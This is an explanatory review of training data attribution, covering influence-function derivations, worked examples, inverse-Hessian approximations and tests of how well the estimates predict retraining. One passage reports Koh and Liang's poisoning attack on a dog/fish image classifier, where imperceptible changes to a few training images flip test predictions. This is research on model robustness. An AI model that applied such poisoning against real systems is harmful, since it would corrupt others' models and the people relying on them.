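# Finding the training examples responsible for a model's failures: influence functions and counterfactual-posterior methods

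## What does it mean for a training example to cause a wrong prediction?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to the examples that trained it. One of its uses is debugging, where the goal is to find which training examples caused a model's mistakes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics to neural networks. These functions estimate how a model would change if one example were removed from its training data. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier et al., 2022) developed counterfactual-posterior methods, which estimate the whole range of models that the data would support without that example. Both methods approximate retraining the model without the suspect example to see whether the mistakes go away,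 because actually retraining it usually takes too much compute.

### Some vocabulary

For example, a small classifier might sort images of handwritten digits into 1s and 7s. Its *parameters*, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. For an image $x$, the classifier returns a probability for each label. The probability of the correct label $y$, written $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, is the *likelihood* of that example. The *loss* is a penalty for predicting badly, usually the negative logarithm of the likelihood. With this loss, the penalty on an image of a 7 is about 0.11 if the classifier gives the label 7 a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training examples.

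The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it shows which small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The data as a whole hold the parameters in place where the training loss curves steeply, so a single example can shift them far only where the loss barely curves.

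Ordinary training produces one setting of the parameters, $\hat\theta$, whereas Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over all possible settings. The *prior* gives the plausibility of each setting before any data are observed. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every training example, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the *posterior*, $p(\theta \mid D)$, where $D$ is the training data. A Bayesian prediction averages the model's predictions over the posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network, so researchers approximate it. The crudest approximation puts all the probability on $\hat\theta$.

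### The failure set

Suppose the classifier misclassifies forty 7s as 1s during testing. Tanno and colleagues call such a collection a *failure set*, $F$. It contains the wrong test predictions whose causes we want to find, each paired with its correct answer. One could also start from a single error, as Koh and Liang do, but a set has advantages.

Errors often share a cause. If an annotator labelled a batch of slanted 7s as 1s, the batch should harm predictions on all the slanted 7s in the test set, while a training image that resembles one smudged 7 affects only that 7. Adding up each training example's effects over the whole test set makes shared causes stand out from those that affect a single image. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that for most methods, the effect on several test examples is simply the sum of the effects on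 each.

Some errors are also more harmful than others. In medicine, a missed disease is generally worse than a false alarm, and fixing one kind of error can worsen the other, so Tanno and colleagues suggest repairing one type of failure at a time. Mixing unrelated errors in a failure set loses much of the benefit of using a set.

Some answers marked wrong are right, and deleting the training data behind them would remove good data, so the answer key needs checking first. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took 1,592 factual questions that their 8-billion-parameter language model was marked wrong on and searched its training text for the passages behind its answers. For 28.5% of the questions, they found passages that supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were right. For example, the model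 gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor", but the answer key listed "comedian".

### The counterfactual, and what it leaves open

The usual meaning of "cause" here is counterfactual: an example is responsible for the failures to the extent that they would lessen without it. To make this exact, remove one example $z$ from the training data, train again, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$. The *leave-one-out effect* of $z$ is the resulting change in the model's behaviour. If behaviour means the loss summed over the failure set, $L(F,\theta)$, the effect is

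$$\Delta(z) = L(F, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(F, \hat\theta).$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression, where it was called "case deletion diagnostics".

A *harm score* estimates this effect with the sign reversed, so it is positive when removing the example would improve predictions on the failure set and negative when removing it would make them worse. If the forty misread 7s have a total loss of 60, and removing one mislabelled training image lowers it to 59.2, the leave-one-out effect is −0.8 and the harm is +0.8.

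Papers differ on the sign of influence. Koh and Liang's influence on test loss is positive for harmful examples, as are the measures in Tanno and colleagues' paper and in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025). Hammoudeh and Lowd use positive values for helpful examples. Tanno and colleagues' formula has the same sign as Koh and Liang's once one writes the loss as a negative log-likelihood, although Tanno and colleagues say that they reverse Koh and Liang's convention.

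Removing one example at a time can miss the effect of a group. If fifty 7s carry the label 1, deleting one of them leaves forty-nine, and the classifier may hardly change, so each of the fifty appears to have almost no effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a related group is often larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. *GUDA* (2026) therefore studies groups in image generators, comparing the model with one that never had a given artistic style or class of object in its training data. Tanno and colleagues likewise define responsibility for a subset of the data, as the rise in the log-probability of the failure set's correct answers when that subset is absent. They then score examples one at a time because there are too many subsets to try. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples individually and taking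 the top few ignores every interaction between them.

The starting point of the second training run also matters. Starting from scratch fits the historical question of which data made the model come out as it did. But a fresh start normally brings new random initial parameters and a new ordering of the examples, so the second model can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to $z$. Tanno and colleagues also object that the retrained model may be so unlike the original that it loses good properties the original had. The alternative is to continue training from $\hat\theta$ with the example left out. Koh and Liang did this to test their estimates for a convolutional network (a standard design for images), training for a further 30,000 steps after each removal. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes further training as the gold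 standard when only the finished model is available. This involves training the finished model further on the full data and, separately, on the data without the example, comparing the results, and repeating the comparison to average out randomness. Further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, but it may miss an early contribution that more training would not undo.

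We must also choose what to measure. Users notice accuracy, but it changes only when a prediction becomes right or wrong. Suppose removing an example raises the probability of the correct label, "7", on a misread image from 0.2 to 0.4, and "1" has the remaining 0.6. The image is still misread, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss falls by 0.69. Loss and log-likelihood both reflect such partial improvements, and for the usual loss they are the same quantity with opposite signs. Other options include the classifier's raw score for a label (its *logit*) and the margin between the correct label's score and those of the other labels.

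Disagreements about whether a method works sometimes arise from these choices. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) sorts the possible mismatches by the behaviour measured, the training procedure and the change made to the data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) sensibly concludes that one should define the target quantity before asking how well a method approximates it.

### Why not just retrain?

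Scoring every example exactly takes $n+1$ training runs for $n$ examples, which is conceivable for a tiny model. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a classifier that trains in 3.29 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Retraining it without each image in turn would take about 46 hours on the same GPU.

Even there, one run per image is too few, because two runs on identical data give somewhat different predictions. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs needed per example grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many runs. At a hundred runs per image, the 46 hours become more than six months. Whoever stores all the trained models can reuse them for any later failure set without further training.

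Computing exact scores is infeasible for large models. Chang and colleagues searched 365 million passages of training text, so exact scores would require retraining an 8-billion-parameter model 365 million times. Scoring every group of examples would take even more retraining. Tanno and colleagues used only 3,000 training images in one experiment, but the number of subsets of 3,000 images has more than 900 digits.

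### Why not look up similar examples?

Searching the training data for the examples that most resemble the failure takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a language model's output and 4.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text in about four and a half seconds. Using such a search as evidence about causes requires assuming that the most similar training examples had the most influence, an assumption stated explicitly in the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025). Liu and colleagues warn against reading their matches as causes of the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which ranks training data by similarity inside the model's own representation, includes the same disclaimer.

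Koh and Liang show how the assumption fails, using a simple linear classifier for 1s and 7s. Many of the training images that hurt its prediction on a test 7 are themselves 7s. Overlap and label alone would imply that every training 7 helps and every training 1 hurts, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the usual measure of overlap between two images. One of the harmful 7s differs so much from the test image, in ways that affect the classifier, that training on it makes the test image less likely to be classified as a 7. Similarity leaves out how well the model already fits the training example (a well-fitted one has little effect) and how strongly the rest of the data resist a change in the parameters.

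In language models, too, the passage that states a fact is often not the one that most affects the model's prediction. Chang and colleagues compared BM25, a classic text search based on shared words, with their own gradient-based method. BM25 was better at finding sentences that state a given fact. But when they trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved sentence, the sentences BM25 found raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.41% on average, against 0.90% for the gradient-based method. Even sentences already known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%. The test favors the gradient-based method, because a single gradient step is close to what a gradient-based score predicts. It also adds examples, whereas the counterfactual removes them, so the exact ratio may not be reliable.

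### What can be wrong with the data, and what else can be wrong

Wrong labels are the most obvious fault in training data, and they occur even in carefully curated datasets. Measurement error or poor image quality can corrupt inputs. An attacker can *poison* the data by adding examples designed to change particular predictions. Imbalance is harder to attribute to particular examples. If a thousand training 7s are plain and a dozen have a crossbar, the classifier may fail on crossed 7s even though every image is intact and correctly labelled. Deleting examples can help only crudely in this case, by reducing the number of plain 7s.

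Much of a harm score's appeal is that it can be computed without first knowing which of these faults is present, but it does not identify the fault. Koh and Liang's harmful 7, for example, was correctly labeled. Someone still has to inspect a high-scoring example and decide whether the label is wrong, the image is damaged, or the example is fine and merely unhelpful for these particular failures.

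Some failures aren't caused by harmful training examples. If the training set contains no crossed 7s, there is nothing to delete, and the fix is to collect some. A model too simple to separate the two digits will keep confusing them whichever examples are removed, and so will one whose optimiser reliably settles on poor parameters. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge such causes but set them aside, on the working assumption that harmful examples are the main reason for the failures. Sorting the training set by harm score will always put some example first, even when removing it would barely help, so the size of the improvement matters as much as the order.

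Missing knowledge may be common in language models. Chang and colleagues traced wrong answers to training passages, most of which did not support those answers. Many were only partial matches that shared a name or place with the question or answer, and they concluded that a model's wrong answers are often guesses from partial information. Deleting those passages would not supply the missing fact.

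## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example?

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Starting from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, it calculates the rate at which the best parameters would change if the example's weight in the training loss were reduced slightly. Extrapolating linearly to zero weight gives an estimate of the best parameters without the example.

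In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) credit the technique to Hampel (1974) and Cook (1979), who worked in robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that a single outlier can pull a least-squares line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. Statisticians at the time worked with small datasets, such as the 24 observations and 10 parameters in a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg, so they could often compute exact solutions. When Koh and Liang brought the formula to machine learning, much of their work went into making it practical to compute for larger models.

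### The derivation

Write the average training loss over $n$ examples as $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. To study one example $z$, subtract $\varepsilon$ times its loss and find the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the contribution of $z$ cancels exactly, so the minimum is at $\hat\theta_{-z}$, the parameters that training without $z$ would give. The method estimates $\hat\theta_{-z}$ from the value and derivative of $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ at $\varepsilon = 0$.

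The loss must have a unique minimum for there to be a single path. A strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss guarantees this. Bae and colleagues add that the loss is guaranteed to stay strictly convex as the example is subtracted only up to $\varepsilon = 1/n$, because beyond that point the example has negative weight.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so every point on the path satisfies

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

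This holds at $\varepsilon = 0$ only if training has fully converged. If training stopped early, $\nabla J(\hat\theta)$ is not zero and the path does not start at the trained model.

The next step uses the implicit function theorem. Suppose the loss has continuous second derivatives and its Hessian at the minimum, $H = \nabla^2 J(\hat\theta)$, is invertible, meaning that the loss curves in every direction. Then the theorem guarantees that $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ is a smooth function near $\varepsilon = 0$, and we can differentiate the equation above with respect to $\varepsilon$:

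$$\left[\nabla^2 J(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} - \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ removes the second term in the brackets and leaves

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient of $z$'s loss points in the direction that increases that loss, so reducing $z$'s weight moves the parameters toward a worse fit to $z$. The factor $H^{-1}$ makes this movement larger in directions where the training loss has little curvature.

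To estimate the result of full removal, multiply this rate by $1/n$:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This estimate extends the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = 1/n$, so it is accurate only if removing the example is a small change. Koh and Liang instead increase the example's weight by $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which gives the same answer.

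The last step translates the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the failure set $F$. By the chain rule, that change is approximately the gradient of the failure loss times the movement:

$$\Delta(z) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(F,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The change must be small here too, because the formula treats the failure loss as linear. The harm score is this quantity with its sign reversed.

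For a logistic regression that separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the formula has a readable form. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The harm that a training image $x$ with label $y$ does to a test image $x_t$ with label $y_t$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\; y_t\, y \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y_t \hat\theta^\top x_t)\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y\hat\theta^\top x)\;\cdot\; x_t^\top H^{-1} x.$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label, first for the test image and then for the training image. A training image that the model gets right with 99.9% confidence has a factor of 0.001, so it has very little influence. The final term is the similarity of the two images, reweighted by $H^{-1}$. The reweighting can make this term negative, which is how a training image of a 7 can harm the prediction on a test image of a 7.

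### A worked example

In a small example, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. The loss on a value $z$ is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so the $\theta$ that minimizes the average training loss is the mean, 4. The failure is a test value of 2, on which the model's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(4-2)^2 = 2$.

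The gradient of the loss on a training value $z$ is $4 - z$, which is $-6$ for the value 10. The Hessian is 1, so removing 10 should move the mean by about $\frac{1}{4}\times(-6) = -1.5$. The gradient of the test loss is $4 - 2 = 2$, so the estimated change in test loss is $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$, which gives a harm score of $+3$. Retraining is easy here, so we can check all four estimates.

| Value removed | True new mean | Estimated new mean | True change in test loss | Estimated change |
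|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 | +0.72 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.5 | +1.56 | +1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.75 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

The estimates rank the values correctly, with 10 as the only harmful one and 1 as the most helpful, but their sizes are wrong. The estimate for 10 is impossible because reducing a loss of 2 by 3 would make it negative.

Two approximations cause the errors. The formula uses the curvature from all four data points, although only three remain after the removal, so each estimated movement of the mean is three quarters of the true one. The formula also assumes that the test loss keeps the slope it has at $\theta = 4$, while the real loss flattens as the mean approaches 2. These errors partly offset each other for the value 10, but for the other three values they add up and make the estimates too small.

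A known remedy for the first error is a Newton step, which fits a quadratic curve to the loss on the remaining data and moves to its minimum. In this example, the step divides by 3 instead of 4 and finds the new mean exactly. Computing the test loss at that mean, instead of estimating it from the slope, then gives all four true changes. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that in 1981 Pregibon found the Newton step remarkably accurate for logistic regression. However, the step requires a new Hessian inversion for every set of examples one considers removing. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) describes a compromise that scores each example with its own Newton step and adds up the scores for a group, with little more computation than ordinary influence functions.

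More data also shrinks the error. For a mean of $n$ values, the estimated movement is $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, which is 75% for four values and 99.998% for 55,000. In linear regression the fraction is $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's *leverage*, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. Leverages sum to the number of parameters when there is no regularisation, so a model with nearly as many parameters as examples can have large errors however large the dataset is. Leverage also varies between examples, so in such a model the estimates can rank examples in the wrong order as well as get the sizes of their effects wrong.

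### Scoring a whole failure set

Because the formula is linear in the gradient of the failure loss, a failure set takes barely more work than a single failure:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each failure and add them up to get $g_F = \nabla L(F,\hat\theta)$.
2. Solve $H s_F = g_F$ for the vector $s_F = H^{-1}g_F$. This is called an *inverse-Hessian-vector product*.
3. For each training example, compute its gradient and take the dot product: the harm score is $-\frac{1}{n}\, s_F \cdot \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

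Suppose the four-number model has a second failure, a test value of 3. The two gradients are 2 and 1, so $g_F = 3$, and since $H = 1$, $s_F = 3$. The harm score of the value 10 is $-\frac{1}{4}\times 3 \times (-6) = 4.5$, which is the sum of its scores for the two failures (3 and 1.5). The errors in those scores also add up. Removing 10 moves the mean from 4 to 2, which is just as far from 3, so the loss on the second failure does not change and the true total improvement is still 2.

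Computing $H^{-1}g_F$ first avoids most of the computation. Computing $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ for each training example and then multiplying by $g_F$ would give the same scores, because $H$ is symmetric, but with 55,000 training images it would mean solving 55,000 systems of equations instead of one. Adding the gradients of the forty misread 7s before solving also reduces forty systems to one.

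Step 3 still takes a lot of computation for large models, because it needs a gradient for every training example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that computing these gradients for a language model's entire training text would cost as much as training the model, which was already millions of dollars for the large models of the time. To reduce the computation, they calculated each training gradient once and used it for many queries. They compressed each query's $s$ vector to fit hundreds of queries in memory, with negligible effect on the scores.

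### Solving without inverting the Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A logistic regression with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with 61 million entries, which a laptop can store. With a billion parameters, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries, and storing them at four bytes each would take about four million terabytes.

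Step 2 needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector. The methods that compute it use Pearlmutter's (1994) trick for multiplying the Hessian by a vector without forming the Hessian itself. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and automatic differentiation can compute it with about as much computation as a gradient.

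*Conjugate gradients* finds $H^{-1}v$ as the value of $t$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$. Each step uses one Hessian-vector product, and the algorithm reaches the exact answer in at most $p$ steps, though it usually gets close in far fewer. But each step passes over all $n$ training examples, and the algorithm works poorly with the noise introduced by using a random sample instead.

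*LiSSA*, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, was designed for such samples. It rests on the matrix version of a series for ordinary numbers:

$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots \qquad \text{for } 0 < a < 2.$$

Each iteration adds one term to the series, estimating the Hessian from a single example or a small batch, so the computation per iteration does not depend on the size of the dataset. The user must first scale the loss so that the series converges, and then average several runs to reduce noise.

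The series converges slowly where the loss is nearly flat. With a curvature of $a = 0.5$, ten terms give 1.998, and the right answer is 2. With a curvature of 0.01, the right answer is 100, but a hundred terms give only 63. A neural network's loss typically has both steep and nearly flat directions, so LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

In a neural network, the Hessian $H$ usually has some eigenvalues (curvatures along particular directions) that are zero or negative. A zero eigenvalue means $H$ has no inverse, and a negative one gives the estimate the wrong sign along that direction. Koh and Liang address this with damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue by replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse of a curvature of 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99, while the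 inverse of a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99.

Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$, for moving away from the original parameters $\hat\theta$. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of retraining without the example while keeping the parameters close to $\hat\theta$. In the four-number example, $\lambda = 1$ would halve every score and leave the ranking unchanged. With many parameters, damping affects some directions in parameter space more than others, so it can also change the ranking.

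Researchers choose $\lambda$ largely by rule of thumb. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a convolutional network, Bae and colleagues used 0.001 in most of their experiments, and Grosse and colleagues used a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. Stopping LiSSA early also adds unintended damping. According to Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, stopping after $k$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to increasing $\lambda$ by $1/(\alpha k)$. They also found that discarding the flat directions made the scores much worse at predicting the results of retraining, so this added damping is harmful.

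Damping alone works only if $\lambda$ exceeds the most negative curvature. Most recent work avoids the problem by replacing the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The Hessian splits into two parts:

$$H = G + R, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_i^\top C_i B_i.$$

Here $B_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ would equal the Hessian if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The remainder $R$ comes from the curvature of the network itself, and it vanishes as the network's fit to every training example approaches perfection. Multiplying $G$ by a vector takes about as much computation as multiplying $H$ by one, so conjugate gradients and LiSSA work with either.

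### EK-FAC

Both algorithms start from scratch for each new failure set. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert and reuses it for every later query.

It first treats the layers of the network separately, ignoring any curvature that links parameters in different layers. Even a single layer is too big to handle directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of $G$ has a trillion entries. But for each training example, the gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by the error signal at its output. If the inputs and error signals were statistically independent, the whole block would be the *Kronecker product* of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Inverting the block would then require only the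 inverses of the two small matrices, which takes about $2\times10^9$ operations instead of $10^{18}$.

The method described so far is the older one, K-FAC. It gets the curvatures wrong because it assumes that inputs and error signals are independent, and they are not. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. These gradients are computed for labels drawn from the model's own predictions, not the true labels. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each measured curvature. For a square layer like this one, the stored matrices take up about three times as much memory as the weights. Once they are stored, each new failure set needs only some matrix multiplications.

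Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores were about as accurate as LiSSA's and orders of magnitude faster to compute when there were several queries. They judged accuracy against a form of retraining that keeps the model close to its original parameters and predictions, because full retraining would have taken too much compute. Taking the dot product of the two gradients without using the Hessian did worse on every task.

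Zhu and Cangelosi argue that for large models EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's, because EK-FAC's error depends only on how well the fitted curvatures match the true ones. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC and the true matrix have the same directions, which is not generally true. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared the directions in small networks and found that they differed more in deeper networks.

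Hong and colleagues also tested each approximation on a network trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times and computed the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. The exact Hessian $H$ and the full Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ generally scored best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with each layer treated separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The choice between $H$ and $G$ mattered far more when training stopped early. Replacing $H$ with $G$ accounted for 72% of the accuracy lost between the exact Hessian and K-FAC after 10 passes through the data, compared with 5% after 1,000 passes.

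LiSSA keeps improving the longer it runs, but more computation cannot reduce EK-FAC's error. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC estimate and uses EK-FAC to rescale each LiSSA-style step, so that flat directions converge about as fast as steep ones. It usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. The largest gain came on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC needs extra simplifying assumptions. With scores averaged over several trained models, the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6. This is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' finding that EK-FAC matches LiSSA, because LiSSA itself often stops well short of the exact answer, which leaves room to improve on both. EK-FAC is still the natural choice for many queries on a large model, but for one important set of failures, a few hundred extra iterations look worthwhile.

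### Tests where the assumptions hold

Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a ten-class logistic regression for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. The model's penalty on large weights made its loss strictly convex, and they trained it to the minimum. They picked a misclassified test image, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual ones. Ten runs of LiSSA with 5,000 iterations each were accurate enough, although together they sampled fewer images than the training set contains. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

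The test covered only the images with the largest estimates, so it could not reveal an influential image that the method had missed. Bae and colleagues instead removed randomly chosen examples, using logistic regressions trained on two medical datasets. The gap between the influence estimate and full retraining, measured on the model's outputs, rounded to zero at three decimal places.

Koh and Liang then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, uses a loss with a sharp corner, where the second derivative does not exist. Away from the corner the second derivative is zero, so the formula does not account for how close an example is to the corner, and the estimates were far too large. Replacing the corner with a slight curve, only for the calculation, raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95. For a small convolutional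 network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 with damping. That network had only 2,616 parameters, and later tests on larger networks found much worse agreement.

They also tested the estimates by using them to attack a model that classified images as dogs or fish. They trained only the last layer of a large pretrained image network, so the problem was again convex. The same calculus estimates how a small change to a training image's pixels would affect the loss on a test image. They followed that estimate to alter training images, retraining the model after each adjustment. The model had originally classified 591 test images correctly, and they attacked each one separately. Imperceptibly altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of these test images, and altering ten flipped all but one.

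### Finding the examples behind an error

In the experiment closest to debugging, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to hospital within 30 days. Only three of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned, and the model began to misclassify many children in the test set. Looking at the model's weights did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

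Influence scores directed attention to the right group of patients. For a misclassified child picked at random, the four children remaining in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned were harmful, and the one who had not was helpful. All four records were correct. The errors came from the 20 missing records, which no ranking of the remaining data could list, so someone still had to notice that three returns out of four was not typical of children. Deleting the three "harmful" records would have left only one child in the training data.

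Wrong labels are easier to find with influence functions. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or legitimate, flipped 10% of the labels at random, and trained a logistic regression on them. They simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. Checking the most influential emails first found the flipped labels sooner and restored test accuracy with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss or checking in random order.

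The researchers assumed the reviewer had no test data, so instead of using a failure set, they scored each email by its influence on its own loss, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The score is high when the model would fit the email much worse if it had not trained on it, which is typical of an email whose label contradicts the rest of the data. In the four-number example (with the factor of $1/n$), 10 scores 9, and the next highest score is 2.25, for the number 1. But a rare, correctly labelled email can also score highly, and so can a mislabelled email that causes none of the errors someone wants to fix.

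## Why do influence functions mispredict retraining in deep networks?

Influence functions assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but deep networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang's estimates agreed with retraining on one small convolutional network, but researchers who tested larger networks found much weaker agreement. They disagree about whether the problem is the estimates, the way people retrain to check them, or the common assumption that the estimates predict the effect of retraining.

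### Tests from irises to ImageNet

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, using networks small enough that the Hessian can be computed exactly. After training for 60,000 steps, they chose the test flower with the highest loss and found the one-sixth of the training flowers with the highest estimated influence on it. They removed these one at a time, continued training from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps, and measured the change in the test flower's loss. Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the measured changes, where 1 means the orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

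For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature to the loss) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with LiSSA made little difference, so the solver was not the main problem. Basu and colleagues attributed part of the error to curvature, which increased with depth, because a first-order estimate is less accurate where the slope changes quickly.

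They then moved to standard image networks, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each network they took two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and removed each of the 40 most influential training images. With weight decay, the rank correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
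| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The deeper networks, lower in the table, generally do worse. But each figure comes from a single test image, and the choice of image matters. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across high-loss test images. Weight decay didn't reliably improve the correlation. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, it raised LeNet's correlation from 0.09 to 0.69 but lowered ResNet-18's from 0.69 to 0.42.

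The estimates were also much less accurate for training images with low scores than for those at the top of the ranking. This matters less for debugging, where people mostly inspect the top-ranked images.

Basu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time, training for two further passes through the data after each removal. The correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss were all below 0.15. However, two further passes with nothing removed lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have a noticeable effect against changes of that size, so this test is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates.

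### Doubts about the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random initial parameters. They found no significant effect of width or depth, and suggested that the earlier trend came from too few runs. Unlike in the original experiment, they retrained and scored only the last layer, which reduces how much depth can affect the results, and they removed the flowers with the highest training loss instead of the most influential ones.

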